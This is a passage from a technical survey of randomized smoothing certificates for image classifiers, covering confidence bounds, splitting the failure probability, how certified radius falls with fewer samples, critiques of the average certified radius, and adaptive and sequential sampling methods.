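| Two, with α/2 each | 0.73σ | 1.02σ |
| One per class for 1,000 classes, with α/1,000 each | 0.51σ | 0.76σ |

Splitting α in two loosens the bounds only slightly and can increase the certified radius a lot. Splitting it among ImageNet's 1,000 classes removes nearly all of that gain at this sample size. The third row follows the approach of *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020), which bounds every class with failure probability α/c for c classes. In most of its experiments, the two-probability certificate was still better than the simple one, but the simple one sometimes gave the larger radius. *Position* (2025) also bounds both probabilities, using a method Goodman published in 1965.

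Voráček bounds p_A and the probability of the rival class with the most votes, allowing each bound to fail with probability α/2. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, this raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61. Delattre and colleagues object that this split relies on a false assumption about how the bounds depend on one another, and they give a numerical counterexample to support their claim that α/c is necessary. But in the setting they describe, the same samples determine both classes and their bounds. If class A is chosen from a separate first batch, as in CERTIFY, α/2 is enough. The true runner-up is a fixed class, even though we do not know which one, so an upper bound computed from its votes fails with probability at most α/2. As Voráček points out, the rival with the most votes may be a different class, but it has at least as many votes as the true runner-up, so its upper bound is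 at least as high and holds whenever the runner-up's does.

Delattre and colleagues' method is a compromise between computing two bounds and computing c. They use the first batch to group the classes. The top class and the runner-up each get their own group, and all other classes start in a shared one. While the shared group has more votes than the runner-up, they move its most frequent class into a group of its own. They then draw the second batch, compute one bound per group, and divide α by the number of groups. On ImageNet there were typically three to five groups. With 10,000 samples, the one-bound certificate did better at low noise, where few classes compete, and dividing α by c did better at high noise. The grouping method came close to the better of the two in both cases and beat both in some intermediate cases.

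*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) tests, for each input, whether the first batch of samples shows a clear winner and a clear runner-up. If both are clear, it bounds both probabilities on 100,000 fresh samples. If only the winner is clear, it uses 1 − L as the upper bound for the runner-up. If the winner is unclear, it abstains.

### From one input to a test set

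The failure probability applies to each input separately. If we certify 10,000 inputs at α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most 10. The actual number is probably smaller because the Clopper–Pearson bound is conservative, and because the network may still be robust within the radius when L is above p_A, even though the theorem no longer guarantees it.

α limits the share of inputs that receive false certificates, but not the share of issued certificates that are false. If a classifier were so poor that p_A was one half or less on every input, CERTIFY would almost always abstain, but every certificate it did issue would have a larger radius than p_A supports.

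Cohen and colleagues show how to correct a reported certified accuracy for such errors. Let Y be the number of inputs, out of m, that CERTIFY classifies correctly with a radius above r. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the true certified accuracy at r is at least

(1/(1 − α)) · (Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α)ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)).

With α = ρ = 0.001, the correction lowers a reported accuracy of 60% on 10,000 images to 59.8%. On the 500 ImageNet images certified in the paper, it lowers 49% to 48.0%. The paper leaves the correction out of its results because it is so small.

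Someone who needs all 10,000 certificates to be valid together, with 99.9% probability, can set α to 10⁻⁷ for each input. With 100,000 samples, this lowers the ceiling from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a competing kind of certificate that needs no sampling, describes even a 0.1% rate of false certificates as too high for security-critical uses, and adds that reducing the rate takes many more samples. Whether 0.1% is too high depends on the application. Sampling can never bring the rate to zero, but reducing it takes fewer extra samples than this objection implies, because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Going from one false certificate in a thousand to one in a million takes twice as many samples to keep the same ceiling, and about 2.4 times as many to keep the same shortfall when the votes are not unanimous.

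### Using the same samples twice

CERTIFY draws fresh samples after picking the class. The algorithm that Seferis and colleagues adapt from it skips this step. It draws n samples once, picks the class with the most votes, and computes the Clopper–Pearson bound from the same votes. Park and colleagues do the same in the standard-smoothing baseline of their 2026 experiments, with 500 to 10,000 samples. The bound assumes that the class was fixed before the count, so reusing the votes can raise the failure rate above α.

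Each class has its own chance of an unusually high count, but the failure rate cannot exceed 2α however many classes there are. This is because a certificate requires L to be above one half, and only one class can have that many votes. Let h(p) be the probability that a class with true probability p gets enough votes for L to exceed one half. By the definition of the bound, h(½) is at most α.

Suppose first that p_A is at least one half. A false certificate can arise in two ways:

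- The top class wins and its bound is above p_A. This has a probability of at most α.
- Another class wins with L above one half. All the other classes together have a probability of 1 − p_A, which is at most one half, so even their combined votes reach the required count with a probability of at most h(½) ≤ α.

The total is at most 2α. If every class has a probability below one half, any certificate is false under the simple formula. The function h is zero at p = 0 and convex up to p = ½, so it lies on or below the straight line between these points, and so h(p) ≤ 2p·h(½). Summing over all classes, whose probabilities add up to one, again gives a total of at most 2h(½) ≤ 2α.

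The failure rate approaches this limit only when two classes nearly tie at one half each. With 100 samples and α = 0.001, a certificate requires at least 66 votes, and a class with probability one half gets that many in 0.09% of runs. That is the failure rate if the class is fixed in advance. If either of two tied classes can win, the rate is 0.18%, which is above the nominal 0.1%. At p_A = 0.6, the chance that another class gets 66 votes is well below one in a million, so the two failure rates are nearly equal.

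Re-using the samples does no harm for most inputs, but the stated guarantee must hold for every input. Running the one-batch version with α/2 restores the guarantee. With 90 votes out of 100, this lowers the certified radius from 0.757σ to 0.726σ, but the first batch is no longer needed.

Splitting the failure probability also works when a certificate estimates a second quantity from the same samples. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) enlarges the radius by estimating both p_A and how fast it changes around the input, and it halves the failure probability allowed for each estimate so that the overall guarantee still holds. With few samples or high-dimensional inputs, the second estimate is so loose that the resulting radius can be smaller than the standard one.

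### When the votes do not measure the right probability

A valid confidence bound is only useful if it bounds the probability that the theorem requires. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) audited a method that bounds a different probability. The method, AuditVotes (Lai and colleagues, 2026), is mainly for graph data, but it has an extension to images that discards noisy copies on which the network is unsure. In the configuration that Khilji and colleagues tested, a copy counts only if its highest class score is above 0.9. The released code then computes the bound from the remaining votes, with the number of remaining copies as n, and puts it into the usual radius formula.

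The radius theorem limits how fast a share of *all* noisy copies can change when the input moves. Suppose the filter discards 90% of the copies and 90% of the rest are classified as A. The code would use 0.9 as p_A, although only 9% of all copies pass the filter and are classified as A. When the input moves, the share of copies that pass the filter can change too, and the theorem does not limit the ratio of the two shares.

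A one-dimensional example from the audit shows the error. Let σ = 1, and let the filter discard every noisy copy between −1 and 1. Copies to the left of this gap are classified as one class and copies to the right as the other, so by symmetry the decision boundary is at zero. For an input at −0.1, the left class gets 57.6% of the remaining copies, which the formula converts to a radius of 0.19, although the input is only 0.1 from the boundary. As shares of all copies, including the discarded ones, the left and right classes get 18.4% and 13.6%, and the two-probability formula then gives exactly 0.1.

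Khilji and colleagues ran the released CIFAR-10 model with σ = 0.25, 10,000 samples per image and α = 0.001. They compared the radii from the released calculation with valid radii for the same filtered classifier, which they computed by keeping the discarded copies in the denominator. They repeated the test on CIFAR-10.1, a later test set that resembles CIFAR-10.

| Accuracy at radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
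|---|---|---|
| Filtered, released calculation | 60.07% | 44.14% |
| Filtered, valid calculation | 32.02% | 17.52% |
| No filter, standard smoothing | 39.17% | 23.95% |

With a valid calculation, the filter lowered certified accuracy by about 7 percentage points, although it had seemed to raise accuracy by about 20. The filter kept an average of 49% of the copies on CIFAR-10 and 35% on CIFAR-10.1.

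Some of the inflated radii were also false in practice. Khilji and colleagues chose 128 CIFAR-10.1 images without looking at the model's output and searched for perturbations that changed the filtered classifier's prediction inside the claimed radius. They found such perturbations for 12 images, at 86% to 99% of that radius, and confirmed each one with 250,000 fresh samples at both the original and the perturbed image. The chance of even one error among these confirmations is at most 0.1%. The 12 cases show that the certificates can fail, but not how often, since a stronger search might find more. Drawing more samples would not repair the released calculation, because it would only bring the bound closer to a probability that the theorem does not cover.

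## How much radius is lost when fewer samples are drawn

A certificate from 100 samples is as safe as one from 100,000, but it covers a smaller radius. The table shows how the certified radius grows with the number of samples, n, for five inputs. It assumes that α = 0.001 and that the number of dissenting votes equals its expected value, rounded to a whole number.

| p_A | Exact radius | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
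|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | abstains | 0.13σ | 0.21σ | 0.24σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 0.76σ | 1.11σ | 1.23σ | 1.26σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 1.35σ | 1.98σ | 2.21σ | 2.29σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 1.50σ | 2.36σ | 2.82σ | 3.00σ |
| 0.9999 | 3.72σ | 1.50σ | 2.46σ | 3.11σ | 3.49σ |

With 1,000 samples, the certified radius is about 86% of the exact radius for inputs with p_A = 0.9 and 0.99. At p_A = 0.6, the exact radius is small, and the safety margin halves it. At p_A = 0.9999, a third of the radius is lost because 1,000 samples can certify at most 2.46σ. The absolute loss grows steadily with p_A, from about 0.1σ to 1.3σ.

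The shortfall also shrinks at different rates for these inputs as more samples are drawn. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 samples cuts it to a tenth at p_A = 0.9, as the usual 1/√n rule predicts, but only to about a fifth at p_A = 0.9999.

### An approximation for the average radius

Seferis and colleagues argue that far fewer than 100,000 samples are enough for most purposes. Their argument starts with one input and replaces the Clopper–Pearson bound with a simpler one based on the normal distribution, p̂ − z_α√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). Here z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, which is 3.09 for α = 0.001. They then average over possible samples, ignoring the curvature of both the bound and Φ⁻¹, and get

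expected certified radius ≈ σΦ⁻¹(p_A − z_α√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n)).

This step assumes at least 30 samples and a p_A that is not close to one. For p_A = 0.9 and n = 1,000 it gives 1.13σ, close to the 1.11σ in the table above. For p_A = 0.999 and n = 100 it gives 2.30σ, although 100 samples can certify at most 1.50σ. The normal approximation fails in the second case because it needs a reasonable number of samples classified as something other than A, and the expected number is 0.1.

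The next step turns this into a fraction of the exact radius. Seferis and colleagues replace Φ⁻¹ with a simple approximation published by Shore in 1982 and follow its tangent line at p_A. The fraction of the radius that disappears is then c·z_α/√n, where c depends only on p_A. They observe that c hardly varies when p_A is above 0.8 and set it to 1.64. If every input loses the same fraction, so does the average, and therefore

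share of the average radius retained ≈ 1 − 1.64z_α/√n.

The paper states this result for values of p_A distributed uniformly between some β ≥ 0.8 and 1. It notes that the distribution need not be uniform, because a constant c gives the same answer for any distribution over that range. If the values are instead distributed uniformly between 0.5 and 1, the shape of the distribution matters, and the constant becomes 2.

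The assumption that c is constant is much less safe. Computed from the exact slope of Φ⁻¹, c is 1.7 at p_A = 0.8, 1.3 at 0.9 and 1.6 at 0.99, so 1.64 is a fair approximation up to 0.99. But c rises to 3.0 at 0.999 and 6.8 at 0.9999, and it keeps growing as p_A approaches one. Most of the test images have a p_A close to one, where 1.64 is too small.

### The measured loss

Seferis and colleagues tested the formula on the trained models of Cohen and colleagues, using every 20th CIFAR-10 test image and every 100th ImageNet image, with α = 0.001. They measured these average certified radii:

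| n | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.50 | CIFAR-10, σ = 1.00 | ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | ImageNet, σ = 0.50 | ImageNet, σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.095 | 0.148 | 0.189 |
| 50 | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.206 | 0.202 | 0.155 | 0.241 | 0.313 |
| 100 | 0.121 | 0.203 | 0.276 | 0.284 | 0.208 | 0.326 | 0.425 |
| 250 | 0.154 | 0.258 | 0.354 | 0.371 | 0.266 | 0.414 | 0.537 |
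| 500 | 0.174 | 0.292 | 0.395 | 0.410 | 0.301 | 0.471 | 0.603 |
| 1,000 | 0.192 | 0.319 | 0.430 | 0.448 | 0.333 | 0.602 | 0.663 |
| 10,000 | 0.238 | 0.385 | 0.501 | 0.513 | 0.477 | 0.734 | 0.875 |

On CIFAR-10, cutting the number of samples from 10,000 to 1,000 reduces the average certified radius by 13–19%, and cutting it to 100 reduces the radius by 45–49%. On ImageNet, the corresponding reductions are 18–30% and 51–56%.

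The last row of the ImageNet columns probably holds results for 100,000 samples, not 10,000. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* lists 0.476, 0.733 and 0.875 for standard noise training at the same three noise levels, all with 100,000 samples. The average radius in the table also rises more than 10,000 samples should allow. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 samples raises the radius of a unanimous image by 0.74σ, which is 0.18 at σ = 0.25, and raises other radii by less. Only 67% of the images count toward the average, so it could rise by at most about 0.12, but in the table it rises by 0.144.

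The other suspect entry is 0.602, for σ = 0.5 and 1,000 samples. By the same reasoning, doubling the samples from 500 could add at most about 0.07 to the average radius, but in the table it rises by 0.13. The other two ImageNet models gain about 10% from the same doubling, which would put the true value near 0.52. With both corrections, the ImageNet models lose roughly 24–30% of their average radius when n drops from 100,000 to 1,000.

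The abstract gives a radius reduction of "≈ 20%" when the number of samples is cut by one or two orders of magnitude. That figure is about right for a tenfold cut from 10,000 samples. A hundredfold cut reduces the radius by somewhat more than 20% when starting from 100,000 samples and by nearly half when starting from 10,000. The percentage is hard to interpret without the starting point, because the same tenfold cut reduces the radius more when few samples remain.

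The next table compares the CIFAR-10 measurements with the formula, both as a share of the average radius at 10,000 samples.

| n | Formula | Measured, four noise levels |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −1% | 22–24% |
| 50 | 30% | 38–41% |
| 100 | 52% | 51–55% |
| 250 | 72% | 65–72% |
| 500 | 81% | 73–80% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 81–87% |

At n = 25 the formula predicts a negative radius, though over a fifth of the radius remains. This is partly because 25 is below the formula's stated range, which starts at 30 samples, but the prediction is also far too low at 50. The error comes from the tangent-line approximation. Φ⁻¹ is steep near one and flattens toward one half, so extending its slope at a high p_A down to much lower probabilities exaggerates the loss. From 250 samples up, the formula predicts too large a radius because it leaves out the ceiling and the growth of c near one. It agrees well at 100 samples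 because the two errors cancel there.

On CIFAR-10, the fraction of the radius lost by drawing 1,000 samples instead of 10,000 falls steadily from 19% at σ = 0.12 to 13% at σ = 1. Because σ cancels in the formula, the noise level can affect this fraction only by changing how p_A is distributed over the images. The loss is probably larger at low noise because more images then have a p_A close to one, and these lose the most.

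### Large radii vanish first

Each radius requires a minimum probability, and the observed vote share must exceed that minimum by some margin for the radius to be certified. The table gives the smallest sufficient share at α = 0.001.

| Radius | p_A required | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 84.1% | 95% | 87.7% | 85.3% | 84.5% |
| 2σ | 97.7% | impossible | 99.1% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
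| 3σ | 99.87% | impossible | impossible | 99.97% | 99.90% |

Drawing only 1,000 samples makes little difference at a radius of σ, since only images with vote shares between 84.5% and 87.7% lose their certification. At 3σ, 1,000 samples are too few to certify any image, however robust it is.

Much of the loss in the average radius comes from this cutoff. For the ImageNet model with σ = 1, certified accuracy at 100,000 samples is still 14.8% at radius 2.5 and 9.0% at radius 3.5. With 1,000 samples, no radius above 2.46 can be certified. The part of the accuracy curve above that ceiling contributes about 0.15 to the average of 0.875. The total loss at 1,000 samples is 0.21, so the cutoff accounts for roughly 70% of it.

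Seferis and colleagues also derive a limit on the loss of certified accuracy. An image counts at radius r if p_A is at least Φ(r/σ). With n samples, p_A must be higher by z_α√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n), which is never more than z_α/(2√n). If the values of p_A are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, their density is 2, so the share of images that fall in this gap is at most

2 · z_α/(2√n) = z_α/√n.

Under this limit, certified accuracy can fall by up to 31 percentage points at n = 100, 9.8 at 1,000 and 3.1 at 10,000. The limit assumes that the images' top-class probabilities are evenly spread, but they cluster near one, where the density is far above 2. The ImageNet model with σ = 0.5 has a certified accuracy of 29% at radius 1.5 with 100,000 samples and zero with 1,000, a loss about three times the limit. Seferis and colleagues compare their limit only with the loss averaged over all radii, which stays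 below it, and they caution that their assumptions may not hold for every model.

Cohen and colleagues used a simpler method to address the same question. For their ImageNet model with σ = 0.25, they recomputed the certified accuracy for larger and smaller sample counts, assuming that the vote shares measured with 100,000 samples stayed the same. This works well for smaller counts, although it ignores the extra scatter. For larger counts, it overestimates the radii of the easiest images. An image with 100,000 unanimous votes would get a radius of 4.35σ from a million votes if they were unanimous too, but at p_A = 0.99999 about ten of the million would go to other classes.

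### Abstention in prediction

Small samples affect prediction much less than certification, because prediction only has to name the leading class. For the ImageNet model with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues counted correct labels, wrong labels and abstentions. They took the leading class among 100,000 samples as the smoothed classifier's true prediction.

| n | Correct label | Wrong label | Abstained |
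|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

To the nearest percent, the procedure returned a class other than the smoothed classifier's own for 0% of images at every sample size, so the wrong labels are the smoothed classifier's mistakes. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 lets the procedure label another 11% of the images, 4 percentage points correctly and 7 incorrectly. Abstaining therefore lowers accuracy by less than the 12% abstention rate suggests.

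These rates are for unaltered images, and an attacker can make them much worse. With 100 samples and votes for only two classes, the procedure abstains unless the split is at least 67 to 33. In the earlier example with p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.4 could lower the leading class's share to about 0.68, and the procedure would then abstain about a third of the time. With 1,000 samples it would almost never abstain. Closer to the edge of the radius, where the share approaches one half, an attacker can force abstention at any practical sample size. Cohen and colleagues point out this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the leading class keeps a margin over the others.

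### Problems with the average certified radius

The argument for drawing few samples relies largely on the average certified radius. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* argues, for three reasons, that the field should stop using this measure.

A useless classifier can have an average certified radius as high as we like. A classifier that always returns the same class has p_A = 1 everywhere, so it is right on every input of that class and gets the ceiling as its radius there. The ceiling has no upper limit as n grows, but at a fixed σ it grows too slowly for this to matter in practice. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the images, such a classifier scores 0.38 with σ = 1 and 100,000 samples. It would need about 150 million samples to match the 0.534 that the paper reports for standard noise training. But noise does not change its output, so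 it could also match that score without more samples if σ were doubled.

The second reason, which matters more in practice, is that easy inputs dominate the average radius because Φ⁻¹ is so steep near one. With 100,000 samples, raising an input's p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to its radius as raising another input's p_A from 0 to 0.76. Inputs with p_A below one half add nothing, and on CIFAR-10 these make up 20–50% of the images after training. A model's average radius can therefore rise while the model gets worse on hard images, and the paper reports this for all the specialized training methods it examined.

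The ranking of classifiers can depend on the number of samples. The paper compares two classifiers at σ = 1 on a task with two equally common classes. One always returns the same class, and the other has p_A = 0.9 for the correct class on every input.

| n | Constant classifier | p_A = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
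| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The first three rows are from the paper, and the last two follow from the same calculation. The classifiers switch order twice below 200 samples, but by margins that would be hard to detect in an experiment. Above 200 samples, the classifier that is wrong on half the inputs leads by a growing margin.

Given this critique, the 20% drop in average radius measured by Seferis and colleagues does not mean that a typical image loses 20% of its radius, because the easiest images account for much of the drop. A user who needs only a moderate radius loses less than the average suggests, but one who needs a radius above the ceiling can no longer certify any image at that radius.

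Differences in sample count also make average certified radii from different papers hard to compare. On ImageNet with σ = 1, the average for the same network rises 32%, from 0.663 with 1,000 samples to 0.875 with 100,000. The best training method in the paper's own ImageNet comparison raises it 22%, from 0.875 to 1.071. A better-trained network certified with 1,000 samples could easily look worse than an ordinary one certified with 100,000. The problem is widespread. Of ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that customized a model and claimed the best results, seven based the claim on this average without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

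For a fixed n and α, the paper recommends reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. When sample sizes differ, it recommends publishing the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with about 100,000 samples per input. If one model has a larger share of inputs that are correctly classified with p_A above every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it is better at any n. Readers can also use this distribution to compute how much radius a model would lose with a smaller n, instead of relying on one constant for all models.

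### Fixed sample sizes in recent work

The certified accuracies reported by Park and colleagues barely change with the sample size, but they are measured at radius zero and so show almost nothing about lost radius. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy was 70.98% with 500 samples, 70.94% with 1,000, 70.89% with 5,000 and 70.88% with 10,000. The figures for FashionMNIST and CIFAR-100 are just as flat. Certified accuracy at radius zero counts every correctly classified image whose lower bound exceeds one half, and their main comparison allows a failure probability α of 0.25 instead of 0.001. At that setting an image needs about 51.6% of 500 votes or 50.3% of 10,000, and few images fall between those thresholds. With α = 0.001, 500 samples would require 57%.

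Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, extend the argument for small samples to models that answer questions about images. Each noisy copy requires a whole generated answer, so using 100,000 copies per input is impractical. A second model sorts the answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, and the votes are then counted as usual. They drop the earlier assumption that values of p_A are evenly spread and maintain that two to three orders of magnitude fewer samples suffice "with minimal loss". This understates the loss in the 2024 measurements, where cutting the samples from 100,000 to 1,000 reduced the ImageNet classifiers' average radius by about a quarter, and cutting them to 100 reduced it by about half. Lin and colleagues describe the 2024 result more cautiously. They say it shows that relatively few samples can give nontrivial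 certificates, but still put the usual requirement for tight bounds at 10,000 to 100,000 samples.

The second model's mistakes also limit how much the radius can grow with more samples. Suppose it mislabels 1% of answers in each direction. Even if every answer is harmless, only 99% of the votes will be for "harmless", and without a correction the radius cannot exceed 2.33σ. A thousand samples already give about 1.98σ.

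Seferis and colleagues correct for an error rate ε by replacing q, a lower bound on the observed share, with (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). This correction is valid if ε is the actual error rate, but it can overstate the radius if ε is only an upper limit. For example, with q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the corrected bound is 0.944, but the bound for a second model that made no mistakes should be only 0.9. They also show that the uncorrected bound is safe when the error rate is unknown but below one half.

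## Deciding how many samples each input needs

The standard procedure draws 100,000 noisy copies of every input, whether the network assigns nearly all of them to the same class or splits them almost evenly between classes. For many inputs, most of these samples are unnecessary. The number needed depends on whether the user wants to know the size of the radius or only whether the input is robust at a particular radius r.

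### Estimating a radius or testing one

Estimating a radius as closely as possible requires a precise value of p_A, so every extra sample helps a little. Testing a radius r only requires knowing whether p_A is above or below the threshold Φ(r/σ), which is 84.1% when σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5. An input with 99% of its votes for one class needs far fewer than 100,000 samples to pass this test.

A test makes a type-1 error when it certifies r for an input whose p_A is too low, and a type-2 error when it withholds the certificate from an input whose p_A is high enough. α limits the probability of a type-1 error, and β is the probability of a type-2 error. The standard procedure fixes α and n, which then determine β.

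Voráček points out that β is then often far smaller than necessary. If the true probability is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the chance that 1,000 samples give a vote share of 0.4 or less is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁹. This bound compares the raw vote share with the threshold and doesn't allow for type-1 errors. With α = 0.001, the share must reach 44.9% to prove a probability above 0.4. An input with a true probability of 0.5 falls short in about 0.06% of runs, so 1,000 samples are still plenty.

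The best possible test for this task is Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s. It requires knowing the true p_A as well as the threshold t, so it serves only as a benchmark. On average it takes about ln(1/α)/D samples, where

D = p_A ln(p_A/t) + (1 − p_A) ln((1 − p_A)/(1 − t)).

For t = 84.1% and α = 0.001, this gives:

| p_A | Robust at r = σ? | Average samples |
|---|---|---|
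| 0.60 | no | 41 |
| 0.80 | no | 1,150 |
| 0.85 | yes | 24,000 |
| 0.90 | yes | 480 |
| 0.95 | yes | 120 |
| 0.99 | yes | 52 |

Only inputs close to the threshold need tens of thousands of samples.

### Why an ordinary bound allows only one look

The Clopper–Pearson bound limits the failure rate only for a sample size fixed in advance. If a user draws 100 samples, computes the bound, and draws more whenever the radius falls short, the failure rate can exceed that limit. Each new check is another chance for a lucky run of votes to make the radius large enough, and the user stops when that happens.

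Suppose p_A lies at the threshold and we test after every vote from the 100th to the 100,000th, each time with α = 0.001. We would issue a false certificate in around 3% of runs, thirty times the allowed rate. With no limit on the number of samples, we would be certain to issue one eventually, because by the law of the iterated logarithm the vote share at some point differs from p_A by more than any fixed number of standard errors.

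The same problem arises when a sample turns out too small. If a test on 100,000 votes is inconclusive, the user cannot simply draw more and test again, because, as Voráček notes, the first test has already used up the whole failure probability.

### Choosing the sample size from a rough estimate

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, keep the task of estimating a radius but accept a small loss. The user sets a maximum sample size, such as 100,000, and a limit on the loss of radius compared with that maximum, such as 0.05. The method then works as follows:

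1. Classify a pilot sample of 1% of the maximum, here 1,000 copies, and compute a two-sided confidence interval for p_A.
2. For each end of the interval, look up the smallest n that keeps the loss within the limit. This table depends only on σ, α, the maximum and the limit, so one table serves all inputs, and computing it takes less than a second.
3. Take the larger n, draw the copies still missing, and compute the ordinary lower bound from all n votes.

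The easiest inputs get the most samples. With σ = 0.5, an input with p_A = 0.9 needs about 2,000 samples to come within 0.05 of the radius it would get with 100,000. An input with unanimous votes needs about 67,000, because its certified radius keeps growing as samples are added. Chen and colleagues also propose limiting the relative loss of radius, which spreads the loss more evenly across inputs but saves fewer samples.

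On 500 ImageNet images with σ = 1, a limit of 0.05 cut the certification time from 962 to 250 minutes, and a limit of 0.10 cut it to 185 minutes. The table compares the method at the 0.05 limit with a fixed sample size close to the method's average.

| Model | Average samples | ACR, adaptive | ACR, fixed | Largest loss, adaptive | Largest loss, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 33,000 | 0.794 | 0.770 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
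| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 26,000 | 0.958 | 0.917 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 22,000 | 0.492 | 0.483 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 21,000 | 0.780 | 0.763 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

For the ImageNet model with σ = 1, a fixed sample of 104,200 gave an average radius of 0.976, so the adaptive method lost only about 2% with a quarter of the samples. The adaptive method helps mainly at large radii. At radius 3.5 it certified 13.4% of the images, while a fixed sample of 26,000 cannot certify any radius above 3.46. At radius 1 it did slightly worse, with 31.8% against 32.6%, because it gives few samples to inputs with a low p_A. The average certified radius favors easy images, so it may overstate the value of this trade-off for a user who cares about moderate radii.

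The limit on the loss is partly heuristic. Chen and colleagues prove that it holds with probability at least 1 − α if the final vote share equals p_A exactly. In a real run the vote share varies around p_A, so the loss in a single radius can exceed the limit. The largest measured loss equals the limit in every row of the table, which suggests that the comparison held the vote share fixed.

The certificate also has a small gap, because the pilot votes help determine n and are then counted again in the final bound, which assumes that n was chosen without looking at them. Keeping the class the pilot votes picked but leaving those votes out of the final count would close the gap. This would take 1,000 extra samples per input, or about 4% of the average in the ImageNet example with σ = 1.

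### Testing in stages

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, test whether an input is robust at a radius r chosen in advance. After picking the class from a separate batch, they draw fresh samples of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 noisy copies in up to four stages. At each stage, the procedure certifies the input if the lower bound on p_A proves robustness at r, and abstains if an upper bound on p_A shows that further sampling would be futile. Otherwise it moves to the next stage, or abstains if there are none left.

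A Bonferroni correction allows each lower bound a failure probability of α/4. The upper bounds share a separate failure probability, β, which limits the chance of giving up early on an input that is robust at r. Dividing α by four would lower the ceiling on the certified radius, so the last stage uses 120,000 samples instead of 100,000 to compensate. Voráček calls the method a heuristic, which is fair for the choice of stages, but its guarantee on false certificates is as rigorous as the standard procedure's.

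For a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25, Horváth and colleagues report the share of inputs settled at each stage:

| r | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 120,000 | Reduction in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75.4% | 16.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 20-fold |
| 0.75 | 48.8% | 11.6% | 29.4% | 10.2% | 6-fold |

At r = 0.25 the average input took about 4,900 samples, and the 3% of inputs that reached the last stage accounted for about 80% of all samples. At r = 0.75, which is 3σ, the first two stages can only abstain, because even 1,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 2.40σ at α/4. Training for more consistent votes raised the saving at r = 0.25 to 34-fold, and an ensemble of ten such networks raised it to 55-fold.

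### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every vote, and with probability at least 1 − α all of these intervals contain p_A. The user can therefore check the interval after each vote and either stop or draw more samples, for any reason, without weakening this guarantee. Voráček builds such sequences for randomized smoothing in two ways.

One construction uses ordinary bounds but computes them only when the sample size has doubled. At n = 2^j, for j = 1, 2, 3, …, it allows a failure probability of α/(j(j + 1)). These probabilities sum to α over all j, so the total stays within α however long the sampling lasts. Each interval remains valid until the next test. At 1,024 samples the allowance is α/110, which makes the margin about 40% wider than that of a single test at α. Because the allowance shrinks slowly, the margin is still only 46% wider at 131,072 samples.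 Testing after every vote would require dividing α much more finely.

The other construction is a betting game. To test a candidate value p for the true probability of class A, start with a wealth of 1 and bet all of it on each vote before seeing it. Put a fraction q on class A and the rest on "any other class". The odds are such that a vote for A multiplies the wealth by q/p, and any other vote multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). If p is the true probability, the average factor is

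p · q/p + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1,

so no choice of q makes money on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α to at most α. When the wealth does reach 1,000, we can therefore rule out p at α = 0.001, whenever that happens.

The wealth grows fastest if q is the true probability of A. This probability is unknown, so Voráček estimates it from the votes so far, with q = (votes for A + ½)/(all votes + 1). The added half vote keeps q away from 0 and 1, where one unexpected vote would reduce the wealth to zero.

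Here is a run for r = σ, where the candidate to rule out is p = 0.841, with 95% of the votes going to A:

| Votes | Votes for A | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 95 | 25 |
| 160 | 152 | 640 |
| 180 | 171 | 1,900 |

The wealth falls at first because the early bets are poor guesses. It passes 1,000 between the 160th and the 180th vote, which certifies the radius. If only 60% of the votes went to A, the wealth would pass 1,000 before the 60th vote, and the method would abstain. A single ordinary test at n = 100 would also have certified the input with 95 votes, but it would not have allowed a second test if the draw had been less lucky.

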